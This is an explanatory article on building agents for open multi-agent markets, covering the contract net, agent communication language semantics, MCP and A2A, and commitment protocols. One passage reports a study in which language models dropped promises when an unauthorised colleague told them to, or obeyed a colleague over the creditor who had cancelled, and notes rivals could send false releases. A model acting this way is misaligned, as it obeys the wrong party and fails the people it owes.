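# Programming agents for open multi-agent systems whose participants cannot be trusted

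## Open systems and the assumptions a programmer loses

An agent is a program that acts on its owner's behalf and decides for itself how to respond to requests. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact, mostly by sending messages over a network. Companies have used these systems to trade in online marketplaces, manage utility networks and schedule deliveries. Autonolas' *Agent-oriented development*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes agents from objects with a slogan from Michael Wooldridge's textbook on the subject: "objects do it for free; agents do it because they want to." An object, the basic unit of many modern programs, runs its code whenever another part of the program calls it. An agent may refuse a request; as Luck and McBurney explain in *Computing as Interaction*, other programs cannot invoke it directly.

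In a closed system, one team designs or controls every agent. The scheduling software that Magenta Technology built for Tankers International, which Luck and McBurney describe, comes close to this. Magenta wrote the agents that match a fleet of very large oil tankers to cargoes, so if two agents interfere with each other, it can fix the code of both. In an open system, agents that outsiders built and own can join and leave, and no agent can inspect another's internal workings. Automated purchasing along a supply chain needs an open system because every company in the chain must take part and none will share its source code.

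*Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a 2008 survey by Artikis and Pitt, defines open systems by three features: the members' internal architecture is not public, members need not share any notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. Many other researchers add that agents may come and go at any time. Each of the three features removes an assumption the programmer could otherwise make. Because an agent's internals are hidden, the programmer can only infer its goals from what it sends. Without a common goal, a member may break the rules deliberately as well as by accident. Unpredictability undermines design methods that work well elsewhere. For example, artificial social systems, one of the approaches the survey reviews, restrict what agents may do by "social laws" and guarantee every agent a lawful way to reach its acceptable goals, but only if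 all the other agents obey the laws too, which nobody can promise in an open system.

Much of this goes back to Carl Hewitt, who worked on the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) expected that applications would come to consist of subsystems that separate groups develop independently, for reasons of competition, economics, geography and differing responsibilities. These subsystems would have nothing in common except the ability to communicate. In his 1985 magazine article *The challenge of open systems*, reprinted in Partridge (1990), Hewitt added that the participants would deal with each other at arm's length, without access to one another's internal information. Their databases, taken together, would always contain contradictions, because nobody can update all of them at once. In *Offices are Open Systems*, Hewitt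 (1987) borrowed from law and proposed due process as a central activity in how organisations handle information.

### Four kinds of bad partner

A stranger's agent can fail its partner for different reasons. A selfish agent works correctly and pursues its owner's profit, keeping a rule or a promise only when doing so is profitable. A faulty agent crashes, loses messages or runs buggy code. An incompetent agent runs as its programmer intended but offers something its owner cannot deliver. For example, a seller may sincerely quote for a type of circuit board that its factory has never managed to produce. A malicious agent's owner will accept a loss to do damage, as when a competitor bids for an order it does not intend to fill in order to stop the buyer's production line.

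Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, in *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, use a coarser classification. They call broken, misconfigured and malicious machines "Byzantine", meaning that they may depart from their specification in any way, and call machines that depart from it only to increase their own benefit "rational". (The A in BAR stands for altruistic.) They argue that a service spanning several organisations has to withstand both kinds of behaviour at once. This classification suits a designer who wants a guarantee against the worst case, but someone choosing a supplier needs the finer one, because broken, misconfigured and malicious machines require different remedies.

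A deposit that a seller forfeits if the goods do not arrive can restrain a selfish seller, whose program compares the deposit with the gain from defaulting. It cannot prevent a crash or stop a saboteur who is willing to lose the money, and an incompetent seller will pay it readily because it expects to deliver. Programmers usually handle faults with timeouts, repeated requests and a second supplier in reserve. But repeating a request to a selfish seller may only give it another chance to raise its price, and the reserve supplier is useless if the same malicious party controls both suppliers.

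Checks on ability also have gaps. A sample board will expose a factory that cannot do the work, but a dishonest seller can send a good sample and ship a bad batch. Cryptographic signatures prove which key signed a message and that nobody altered it in transit. They don't prove that the contents are true, and an incompetent seller can validly sign a delivery date it cannot meet. A programmer therefore has to ask which bad partner each defence addresses and what the other three could still do.

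### Speech acts and the BDI model

Most agent communication languages are based on speech acts, an idea from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who observed that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering, warning and apologising. Each message carries a label, the performative, that identifies the act the sender is performing. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined a widely used set of performatives. FIPA (2000) illustrates the one for a call for proposals with an agent asking another for its terms for selling 50 boxes of plums. The message has fields for the sender, the receiver, the action and the vocabulary that defines the words used, here "fruit-market". FIPA formally defines the act in terms of what the two agents believe and intend, an approach called mental-state semantics, but in an open system nobody can inspect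 those beliefs.

A common design for an agent is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model. Beliefs are the information the program holds about the world, such as a seller's latest quote. Desires, or goals, are the states of affairs it should bring about. Intentions are the courses of action it has settled on and is carrying out, which it drops only for a reason, such as the goal becoming impossible. A BDI agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, picks a goal, selects a plan from a library its programmer wrote, and executes the next step. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such explicitly programmed agents with newer ones that run on large language models, whose behaviour derives from knowledge implicit in the model's training. The programmer of a BDI agent can at least read its beliefs and plans, but a trading partner cannot inspect the internals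 of either kind of agent.

### The contract net protocol

A protocol specifies which role may send which message, and when. The classic protocol for handing out work is the contract net, which Smith designed for networks of processors that share the parts of one large problem (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). The processor with a task to give away acts as manager, and the one that takes it on acts as contractor. No processor has a fixed role, so a contractor may divide its task and become the manager of the pieces.

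The exchange starts with a task announcement, which FIPA calls a call for proposals in its later version. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that tracks vehicle traffic. Node 25 announces that it needs signal data, that bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, and that each bid should give the bidder's position and list its sensors.

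Nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received, in this example by distance from the manager, and bid on the one they rank highest. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists its three sensors. The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can make an award before the deadline, as soon as one is satisfactory. Node 25 sends node 42 an award specifying two of its three sensors. The manager does not notify the losing bidders, because rejections would add a great deal of traffic.

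The contractor then does the work, sending interim reports if the manager requests them, and reports the result. If the contractor breaks down, the manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and give it to another node.

FIPA's version keeps this order, with explicit acceptances and rejections. JADE, a Java toolkit for agents, provides much of it ready-made. Its *ContractNetInitiator* component implements the manager's role, but the programmer still has to write the methods that handle replies, including all the logic for choosing which proposal to accept.

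Smith included no test of whether a bid was true, and in his setting he hardly needed one. In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (1981), Smith and Davis said they were building a whole system from scratch for a single task. They wanted a framework for cooperation "between willing entities", and they set aside the problem of enforcing compromise between incompatible ones. A bug could make Node 42 submit a false bid, but the node has no reason to exaggerate its sensors. It earns nothing from a contract, has no separate owner who could profit, and would only spoil the traffic map that the whole network exists to produce.

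In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) noted that virtually all researchers in distributed artificial intelligence gave their agents identical or at least non-conflicting goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and rejected it as a description of the real world, where conflict between agents is common but seldom total, so some bargain is usually possible.

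Sandholm (1993) applied the contract net to competing transport companies, whose dispatch centres trade deliveries. Each centre bids its marginal cost, the amount by which one more delivery would raise the cost of its routes, and the lowest bid wins. This gave the companies a formula for bidding, which Smith had not specified. However, a centre that expects to be cheapest by a wide margin could still profit by bidding above its marginal cost.

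### Buying circuit boards, first closed and then open

A buyer's agent is seeking a batch of circuit boards worth 120 to the buyer. Three sellers can make the batch, at a cost of 70 for seller A, 80 for seller B and 95 for seller C. Each seller's cost is private.

Suppose first that a single company owns all four agents and one team programmed them. The buyer's agent sends out a call for proposals with a specification and a deadline. The sellers reply with their costs, 70, 80 and 95. The buyer's agent picks the lowest, A makes the boards and reports back, and the company gains 120 − 70 = 50. Any payment from the buying department to the workshop is internal bookkeeping. If A's machines break down, the buyer's agent repeats the call, B takes over and the company still gains 40.

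If every agent now has a different owner, the buyer's unchanged code still picks the lowest bid and pays the winner the price it bid. Seller A would earn nothing by bidding 70, so it guesses that its rivals will stay above 90 and bids 88. B is more cautious and bids 84. C bids 65, although it cannot make the batch for less than 95.

| Seller | Private cost | Bid in the closed system | Bid in the open system |
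|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 88 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 65 |

The buyer's agent awards the contract to C and rejects the others, who take on different work. Shortly before the delivery date, C reports that its material costs have gone up and demands 110. It is too late to start again, and paying 110 still leaves the buyer 10 better off than having no boards, so its agent pays. C makes a profit of 15. Together they gain 25, half of what the closed system gained with the same factories. Even without C, the result would have been worse than in the closed system, because B would have won at 84 and made the boards at a cost of 80, when A could have made them for 70.

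The buyer's programmer had relied on at least five assumptions that held in the closed system but fail in the open one, though the code contained no bug in the usual sense.

**Truthful bids.** A and B overstated their costs and C understated its own, and each had a reason to. The buyer also has a reason to hide the most it would pay. In Sandholm's system, an announcement includes the highest price the sender will pay, based on what it would save by handing the delivery over. If the buyer in the circuit-board market did the same, it would publish the figure 120, and C would know how much it could charge. Certain auction rules make an honest bid the most profitable one, but simply awarding the contract to the lowest bidder at the price it bid does not.

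**Stable names.** Node 42 in Smith's network is always node 42. In an open market, C can drop its name after this episode and return under a new one, or one owner can register as A, B and C and submit bids of 117, 118 and 119 that only appear to compete. *On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a technical report from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, points out that security comes down to authentication in a closed environment, where partners are familiar. Among strangers, even a true identity can be uninformative, so the buyer has to rely on credentials and on what other agents believe, including the seller's reputation.

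Programmers of open systems cannot assume that replies will arrive. Smith assumed that a lower layer of software delivers messages reliably and that clocks are synchronized. Autonolas warns its developers to expect neither: a request may get lost or arrive late, and its recipient may answer too late to be useful, or never. The buyer cannot tell a crash, a lost message and a deliberate silence apart. In Smith's design, a manager that receives no bids can ask the nodes whether they are busy, ineligible or not interested, and may relax its requirements if all of them are ineligible. Sellers who are strangers could abuse this by claiming to be ineligible until the buyer accepts a cheaper grade of board.

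A programmer in an open system cannot assume that other agents will keep their promises. Bids in the contract net are binding only because Smith's program makes a node that wins several contracts queue them and work through the queue. Sandholm's agents also honor their bids, and one that wants to leave the network stops bidding and waits until it has heard the outcome of every bid it has made. Nothing compels an outsider to put such code in an agent. Even Rosenschein and Genesereth, who dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent, still assumed that agents must carry out a deal once they have made it. The FIPA (2002) standard for a simple request also lets either side reply at any point that it did not understand, which may end the conversation and void any commitments made in it. A seller that regrets its price could use this reply to back out of the sale.

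**Shared vocabulary.** Smith's nodes all describe tasks in one language, to which the designer adds terms for each application. This is laborious but safe when one team designs every node. Independent sellers, however, may attach different meanings to the same word. If the call asks for "tested" boards, one seller may test every board and another only a sample from each batch, and both will be answering honestly. Naming a vocabulary in the message, as FIPA's plum order does, helps only if both programmers interpret its definitions the same way. Smith's nodes could also request missing procedures and receive them over the network, ready to run, but in an open system the buyer would be running code from a stranger who may wish it harm.

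## Choosing a message language and knowing what it promises

Suppose seller A tells the buyer's agent that it has 500 circuit boards ready to ship. What the buyer's agent may conclude depends partly on the agent communication language they share, because each language defines its message types differently. The best-known are KQML and FIPA-ACL, and researchers argued for years over what their messages mean. Newer agents, especially those that run on language models, more often use the protocols MCP and A2A. These standardise how programs find each other and pass work to each other, but leave the meaning of most statements to the application.

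### One message in two languages

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that began in the late 1980s. Seller A's report might look like this in KQML:

```
(tell
  :sender       seller-a
  :receiver     buyer
  :in-reply-to  q17
  :language     Prolog
  :ontology     circuit-boards
  :content      "in_stock(board7, 500)")
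```

The performative, tell, marks the message as a statement rather than a question or an order. The in-reply-to field identifies the message as a reply to q17, the buyer's earlier question. The last three fields give the language of the content (here Prolog, a logic programming language), the vocabulary that defines terms such as "in_stock", and the statement itself. A program can sort and forward the message without interpreting the content.

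KQML models each agent as having a virtual knowledge base. A tell reports on the sender's knowledge base, and a query tries to get information from the receiver's. The performatives had no precise definitions at first, so different projects used the same ones to mean different things, and KQML split into dialects.

FIPA based its own language on Arcol, which France Télécom had developed with a formal semantics from the start. The same report in FIPA-ACL has a similar layout:

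```
(inform
  :sender           (agent-identifier :name seller-a)
  :receiver         (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :in-reply-to      q17
  :protocol         fipa-query
  :conversation-id  order-42
  :language         fipa-sl
  :ontology         circuit-boards
  :content          "((in-stock board7 500))")
```

The protocol and conversation-id fields identify the exchange the message belongs to, so the buyer's program can reject an inform that arrives when a different kind of message is expected. The content is written in SL, a logic that can also express what agents believe and intend.

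Any parser can check that these messages are well formed, but an early version of FIPA's library of performatives also required an agent that implemented a performative to follow its formal definition. The only performative that every agent had to implement was not-understood, which reports that the agent could not understand a message. Two fully compliant agents might therefore have no other message type in common.

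### What inform and tell mean

FIPA defines a performative by a condition that must hold when the sender uses it and an effect that the sender may hope to achieve. Write s for the sender, r for the receiver, φ for the content and B(s, φ) for "s believes φ". The definition of inform is then:

- Condition for sending: B(s, φ) ∧ ¬B(s, Bif(r, φ) ∨ Uif(r, φ))
- Intended effect: B(r, φ)

B(s, φ) is the sincerity condition, which requires seller A to believe that the boards are in stock. In the rest of the condition, Bif(r, φ) means that the receiver believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif(r, φ) means that it considers one of the two probable. Seller A must therefore not believe that the buyer already has an opinion on the matter. FIPA provides another performative, confirm, for when the seller thinks the buyer is unsure, and disconfirm for when it thinks the buyer wrongly believes the boards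 are sold out, so the seller has to guess what the buyer believes to choose the right one.

An agent breaks this rule in ordinary business when it restates an agreed price to close a deal, because it knows that the other side already believes the price is agreed. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) drops the condition about the receiver's beliefs, which it regards as a convention of human conversation, and keeps the sincerity condition.

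They also separated the delivery of a message from its effect. Delivery gives the receiver only the belief that the sender sent the message. Paurobally and colleagues treat the step from "seller A sent this" to "the boards are in stock" as an assumption about the sender's trustworthiness that is independent of the language. The buyer's programmer has to write that assumption into the code. Copying the content of every inform straight into the program's beliefs amounts to assuming that all strangers are honest and well informed.

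Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin gave KQML's tell a similar definition in the 1990s. Before sending, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to decide whether to believe it. The receiver must also intend to decide, which rules out unsolicited announcements. Afterwards the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, and the sender knows that the receiver knows this, unless the receiver replies with an error or a "sorry" message.

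The outcome is more modest than FIPA's, since the buyer learns only that seller A believes the boards are in stock and may still doubt that they are. Even this depends on sincerity, because the buyer cannot know that seller A holds this belief if seller A is lying and does not hold it.

### Singh's objection

In 1998 Munindar Singh argued that definitions of this kind could not work among independent agents. In his view, a standard is useless unless somebody can test whether a program complies with it, because when a transaction breaks down, the parties need to find out which program was at fault. To test seller A's inform message, they would have to know whether seller A believed what it said, and no outsider can check that.

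Even with access to the code, a tester might not be able to tell whether an agent believes what it says. In Singh's example, an agent announces that it is raining. The tester could require the string "raining" to appear in a data structure named "beliefs", but most programs have no such structure, and two programs with identical "beliefs" structures can still behave differently. Without that requirement, anyone can claim anything about what a program believes. Compliance then depends on documentation, and a programmer could achieve it by adding a comment that the program is correct.

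Singh also thought that a language that assumes sincerity is unusable for commerce or negotiation, where people rely on conventions instead. Someone who bids for an item at Sotheby's owes the price, whatever they privately intended. Singh therefore proposed defining messages by their public effects, chiefly the commitments they create. This approach is called social semantics.

The objection combines two obstacles, hidden code and the lack of an agreed way to determine a program's beliefs from its code. Even if seller A's owner published the source code, the buyer would still need a rule for deciding what the program believes.

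### What a checker would need

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Michael Wooldridge (1999) turned the objection into the mathematical problem of deciding whether a given program respects a language's formal semantics whenever it communicates. The sincerity condition then becomes a specification like any other. Checking it requires the program's text, a rule for when a program in a given state believes a statement, and a procedure for deciding whether the condition holds every time the program sends a message. FIPA's language has no rule for when a program believes a statement, because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to arbitrary programs.

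Wooldridge's solution replaces belief with knowledge, in the sense used to analyse distributed systems. A program's local state is the line it has reached and the values it holds in memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system in which it has the same local state. A program whose variable x holds 5 knows that x is 5, whether or not it keeps a list of beliefs. An agent may send an inform only if it knows the content. The language also has two performatives for making promises, commit and refrain. Wooldridge found no such performatives in KQML or FIPA-ACL.

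He illustrates this with an eight-line program. It sets x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. Then it adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, and makes the announcement. Another line announces that x is not 5, but the program skips it whenever x is 5. The program conforms because its own variables guarantee that every message it can send is true, and a checker can establish this from the program's text alone.

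Wooldridge's 1998 conference paper examined how hard such checking is in general. According to a summary in Agent Communications Vault's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, a language counts as verifiable if an algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the program meets the conditions on the messages it sends. For FIPA's 1997 language the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

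Wooldridge also constructed two simpler languages for which the problem is decidable, meaning that a checker will always reach an answer. One uses propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". The other adds a knowledge operator that refers to program states. In both, the problem is co-NP-complete, so a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every program.

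Wooldridge defines belief, but in an open market this helps less than it seems to, because a checker still needs the program's text and seller A's owner will not hand it over. An independent laboratory could inspect the code in confidence, but the buyer would then have to trust the laboratory and would need evidence that the program answering its messages is the one the laboratory inspected.

The language also makes a sender wait until the receiver has taken the message, and its rules guarantee that the receiver will take it. Nobody can guarantee that when the agents are strangers, so a partner that never reads its messages could freeze the seller's program.

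The word "know" creates another problem because knowledge, unlike belief, cannot be false. A program that reports stock from a database therefore conforms only if the database is never wrong when the program sends a message. An honest seller whose records are right 99 times out of 100 does not conform, although most buyers would be glad to deal with it.

### Belief as a list and belief as a public record

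Some researchers answered Singh by considering a narrower range of programs. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, the interpreter maintains an explicit list of each agent's beliefs. "Seller A believes that the boards are in stock" means that seller A's list contains "the boards are in stock". The semantics can then specify exactly how a message changes the receiver's list, and verification tools can check claims about an agent's beliefs.

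This settles where a tester should look, but only for agents written in AgentSpeak. A seller whose agent is an ordinary Java program, or runs on a language model, has no such list, even though a common language was meant to let agents built in different ways deal with each other. Sincerity is also easy to fake, because a dishonest owner can make the program add the entry just before it sends the message and delete it just afterwards, and such a program formally never lies.

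Another reply keeps the idea of belief but makes it public. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, call a piece of information grounded for a group when the members have publicly expressed it and accepted it as true, whatever they think in private. Write G(K, φ) for "φ is grounded for group K". For a group with one member, this is the same as ordinary belief. When seller A informs the buyer that the boards are in stock, the result is:

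G({seller A, buyer}, G(seller A, in stock))

In words, it is now established between the two that seller A believes the boards are in stock. This follows from an observation in speech act theory that anyone who asserts something expresses a belief in it, even when lying. Gaudou and colleagues therefore replace FIPA's private conditions for sending a message with public ones, such as that the sender has not already expressed the same belief to the group. Anyone with a complete record of the conversation can check these public conditions.

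In their example, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart but tells agent 1 that agent 2 is not. Agent 2 then joins the conversation, and agent 0 tells both agents that agent 2 is smart. The logic allows this because the statements are grounded for different groups. It only forbids a statement and its opposite from being grounded for the same group at the same time. Seller A could likewise promise the same 500 boards to two buyers in separate conversations without contradicting itself in either. The buyers would have to compare their records to catch this.

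This approach provides no test of whether the seller was sincere or the statement true. It also doesn't determine whether anyone owes an action, because Gaudou and colleagues set out only to record what the parties have established. They assume that everyone attending a conversation perceives each message completely and correctly. On a real network, the programmer has to approximate that with acknowledgements and logs.

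Those acknowledgements need careful wording. If the buyer replies that it accepts the report as true, the claim itself, that the boards are present, becomes grounded for both parties, and the buyer has publicly endorsed it without checking. The buyer can avoid this by confirming only that it received the report.

### What MCP and A2A specify

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer and A2A the horizontal one. In the circuit-board market, a seller could use MCP to let a buyer's agent query the seller's stock database directly, and A2A to let the buyer hand a whole order to the seller's agent.

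In MCP, a client asks a server which tools it offers, then calls one, such as "check_stock", with arguments such as a part number. The main change in the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, was to remove sessions, which tied a series of calls together, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a quote, now issues a handle that the client passes back as an ordinary argument. The seller's programmer has to decide how long the handle stays valid and whether a different client may use it.

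Each request now repeats its method and name in the HTTP headers so that gateways can route it without opening the body. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to reject a request whose headers and body do not match. Lists and resource reads carry a field, ttlMs, which gives the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the answer as fresh. If seller A publishes its stock list with a ttlMs of 60,000, the buyer's agent may reuse the list for a minute. This does not reserve any boards, and another buyer may take them in the meantime.

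The revision also changes how a client identifies itself to the server that grants access. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that MCP now deprecates on-the-spot registration in favour of metadata documents that describe the client.

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts both protocols, reduces it to four objects:

- **Agent Card:** a file in which an agent describes itself. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists its fields, among them a name, a description, a version, the agent's capabilities, the interfaces through which others can reach it, in order of preference, and the security schemes it accepts. An agent normally publishes the card at a standard location on its own web domain.
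- **Task:** a unit of work with an identifier, a state, a history and results. A task may be submitted, working, or waiting for input or for authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
- **Message:** one or more parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data.
- **Artifact:** what the task produced, such as a quotation or a test report.

A2A was designed from the start for agents that are opaque to each other. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* aims to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. Hewitt described this situation in the 1980s. Designing for it makes A2A a more natural fit for an open market than a language that refers to its users' beliefs.

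A2A relies on ordinary web practice for authentication. An agent's card lists the kinds of credential it accepts. The client obtains the credential separately and sends it in the HTTP headers, as an early version of the documentation in Glama's *a2a docs* explains. The buyer can then confirm that it is dealing with the holder of a certain account or key, but not that the holder is a competent factory. Signed identities and proof that an owner has authorised a payment are also separate matters.

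Version differences can still break a conversation. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that version 1.0 renamed the state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and removed a field that older programs used to tell objects apart. A buyer's agent written for the previous version may not recognize that its order is in progress. Unlike the drift between KQML's dialects, this problem shows up in testing and has a documented fix.

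### How much meaning A2A leaves out

Some FIPA performatives roughly correspond to A2A task states. A FIPA agent declines a job by sending `refuse`, and an A2A agent does so by marking the task `rejected`. FIPA's `failure` corresponds to `failed`, and an `inform` that the work is done corresponds to `completed`. A2A's designers defined each of these states as a stage of a task and attached no condition about what the sender believes.

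A2A has no counterpart for negotiation. Its messages are labelled as coming from the client or from the agent doing the work, but not as statements, proposals or promises. Suppose seller A writes, "500 boards in stock, yours for 88 if you order today." This might be a remark about current prices, an offer that the buyer can accept, or a promise to hold the boards until midnight. In FIPA-ACL, the seller would have to choose between inform and propose. With A2A, the buyer's program has to interpret the text, perhaps with a language model, and may reach a meaning the seller didn't intend. Programmers who want to run a contract net over A2A must agree separately on how to mark calls, bids and awards. They can use an A2A extension for this, but it helps only when both sides have implemented it.

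However, A2A does better than FIPA-ACL on Singh's test of compliance. An outsider can use the card and the messages to check nearly everything A2A requires of seller A, such as that the card has its compulsory fields and that a finished task has not restarted. This is possible because A2A requires very little. A seller still follows the protocol if it marks a task as completed and attaches a blank page as the artifact.

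Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that semantics had dominated the debate about the older languages at the expense of practical issues that developers needed to resolve. A2A, by contrast, deals with many practical issues, such as discovery, long-running work and authentication, but leaves the semantics largely unspecified.

The industry's joint work so far has followed the same pattern. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, with the backing of more than 150 organisations. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), less than a year after its launch, reported 305 member organisations and announced four more projects, bringing its total to ten. The new projects cover how agents acquire skills, how applications communicate with models, how developers train and evaluate agents, and where agents can run safely. None is about what an offer or a promise means. A month later,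 rival AI companies were working together on further protocols to let agents communicate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026).

### The boards are not in stock

Suppose seller B offers to make the batch for 84 and deliver it in four weeks. Seller A asks 88 but reports that the boards are in stock. The buyer is in a hurry, so its agent orders from A. When the buyer's driver arrives, the warehouse is empty. Seller A then makes the boards in four weeks at its usual cost of 70, for a profit of 18. If A had admitted that it had no stock, it would have lost the order to B and earned nothing.

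Seller A had a motive to lie, but an honest seller could have sent the same message. Its database might have been out of date, another customer might have bought the boards an hour later, or its programmer might use "in stock" for boards that a supplier holds. The table shows what the buyer can conclude in each language, assuming that seller A sent the message and that the boards were already missing then.

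| Language | On receiving the message | On finding the warehouse empty |
|---|---|---|
| KQML, tell | If A is sincere, A believes the boards are in stock | The content was false; A may still have complied |
| FIPA-ACL, inform | If A complies, it believes the boards are in stock and does not think the buyer has an opinion | The content was false; A may still have complied |
| Wooldridge's language, inform | If a checker has verified A's program, the boards are in stock | A's program broke the rules, whether or not A was honest |
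| Gaudou and colleagues, inform | A has publicly expressed the belief that the boards are in stock | A cannot consistently deny having expressed it, but owes nothing as a result |
| A2A, message | The holder of A's credentials sent this content | The content was false; A broke no rule of the protocol |
| MCP, tool result | A's server returned this answer to this call | The answer was false; A broke no rule of the protocol |

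FIPA's rule also doesn't match the buyer's interests. If A's records wrongly show 500 boards, A complies with the rule when it sends an inform saying it has them, even though the message is false. If the records wrongly show none and A claims to have 500 in the hope of winning the order, its inform violates the sincerity condition, even if 500 forgotten boards are on a shelf. The buyer could get its boards in the second case but not in the first, and it can't tell from the messages whether A followed the standard.

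Only in Wooldridge's language can the empty warehouse prove a violation, because the sender must know what it states, and a program cannot know something false. The buyer does not need to see A's code, but it does need evidence of what was in the warehouse when A sent the message. The driver arrived later, and if another customer bought the boards in between, A's statement was true and A broke no rule in any of the six rows.

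In any of these languages, the buyer's programmer can reduce the damage by having the agent ask more specific questions. The answer to "Are the boards in stock?" may be true for only a minute. The agent can instead ask how many boards of a given part number are in a named warehouse, when they were last counted, and whether the seller will reserve them until a stated hour. It should store the answer as "seller A stated this at 10:05", with the original message, separately from the facts it acts on without further checks. Before paying extra for immediate delivery, it can ask for a receipt from the warehouse operator, if the operator is independent of the seller.

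## Specifying protocols and commitments that outsiders can check

When the buyer's driver found an empty warehouse, the buyer could not point to a rule that seller A had broken under most of the message languages. Because nobody can inspect another agent's beliefs, Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* translates each type of message into commitments that anyone who has seen the message can work out. An agent that sends an inform message commits itself to the content being true. If the boards were missing when seller A reported them in stock, seller A broke that commitment, whether it was lying or had poor records.

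The same message also commits seller A to believing what it reports. Singh accepts that agents in an open system cannot safely tell whether another agent is sincere, so he omits this commitment from the part of the semantics meant for building and checking protocols.

Commitments define what messages mean, and a protocol determines which messages an agent may send and when. Designers can specify the two separately and change one without rewriting the other.

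### The life cycle of a promise

Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Suppose seller A offers the boards for 88 and promises to ship by the end of day five if the buyer pays by the end of day three:

C(seller A, buyer, payment of 88 by day 3, shipment by day 5)

Cupid is a language for defining commitments in terms of the messages that agents exchange. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, use it to build commitments into agent code. Seller A's promise looks like this in Cupid:

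```
commitment ShipBoards SellerA to Buyer
  create     offer
  detach     payment [, 4]  where "paid >= price"
  discharge  shipment [, 6]
```

Cupid's time limits exclude the final moment, so if the program counts in whole days, "[, 6]" means by day five. If a programmer wrote "[, 5]" for a day-five deadline, the seller would have one day too few.

The offer creates the commitment, but seller A owes nothing until the buyer pays. A payment of at least 88 by day three detaches the commitment, meaning that seller A now owes the shipment unconditionally. Without such a payment, the commitment expires. Shipping by day five discharges the commitment. If the buyer has paid and seller A has not shipped by the end of day five, seller A has violated the commitment.

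Seller A may also ship before the buyer pays. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a conditional commitment does not require the condition to come before the result. Early shipment discharges seller A's commitment, but it obliges the buyer to pay only if the buyer has also made a commitment, for example through an acceptance that means "if you ship by day five, I will pay".

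*Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* also calls a commitment safe if the debtor has enough control to be sure of discharging it. Seller A depends on a carrier, so its program should obtain the carrier's commitment to collect the boards before it sends the offer. If the carrier then fails to collect them, seller A, as the debtor, is still liable to the buyer.

The buyer can release seller A from the promise, for example if it no longer needs the boards. Only the creditor (here, the buyer), or someone authorised by the creditor or the system's rules, can do this. Otherwise seller A could excuse itself, and a rival could cancel the buyer's order. Cupid has no separate event for release, but a designer can add a release message from the buyer and list it as another way to discharge the commitment before the deadline.

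Language models often misjudge whether they have been released from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in simulated office chats. In each chat the model promised a member of staff, the creditor, to do something once a condition held, and in most of them somebody later cancelled the request. With no instructions about who may cancel, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague without the authority to cancel it told the model to. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, made the opposite mistake and carried out the promise in 69% of runs where the creditor had cancelled it. In another test, the creditor cancelled and a colleague then told the model to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs.

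A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised the accuracy of gpt-6-luna from 29% to 49%, and a ledger in which the model recorded its own commitments raised it further, to 83%. The people in these chats worked for one company, but in an open market a rival may profit from sending a false release. The seller's programmer should therefore have ordinary code, rather than a model, check that the sender's verified identity matches the creditor's.

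### When a breach becomes visible

An agent works out the state of a commitment from the messages that it has sent and received itself. In Azorus, each agent's software also dates every message by its own clock at the moment of sending or receiving. The two parties can therefore hold different records of the same promise, as happens here when seller A's shipment notice spends two days in transit:

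| Day | Event | Buyer's record | Seller A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller A's offer reaches the buyer | Created | Created |
| 2 | The buyer sends its payment | Detached | Created |
| 3 | The payment reaches seller A | Detached | Detached |
| 5 | Seller A sends a shipment notice | Detached | Discharged |
| 6 | The notice has still not arrived | Violated | Discharged |
| 7 | The notice arrives | Violated | Discharged |

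The buyer sees a breach from the start of day six, while seller A believes it kept its promise. The dispute would have been worse if the payment had arrived late, on day four. The buyer would then have considered the shipment due, and seller A would have considered its offer expired while holding the buyer's 88.

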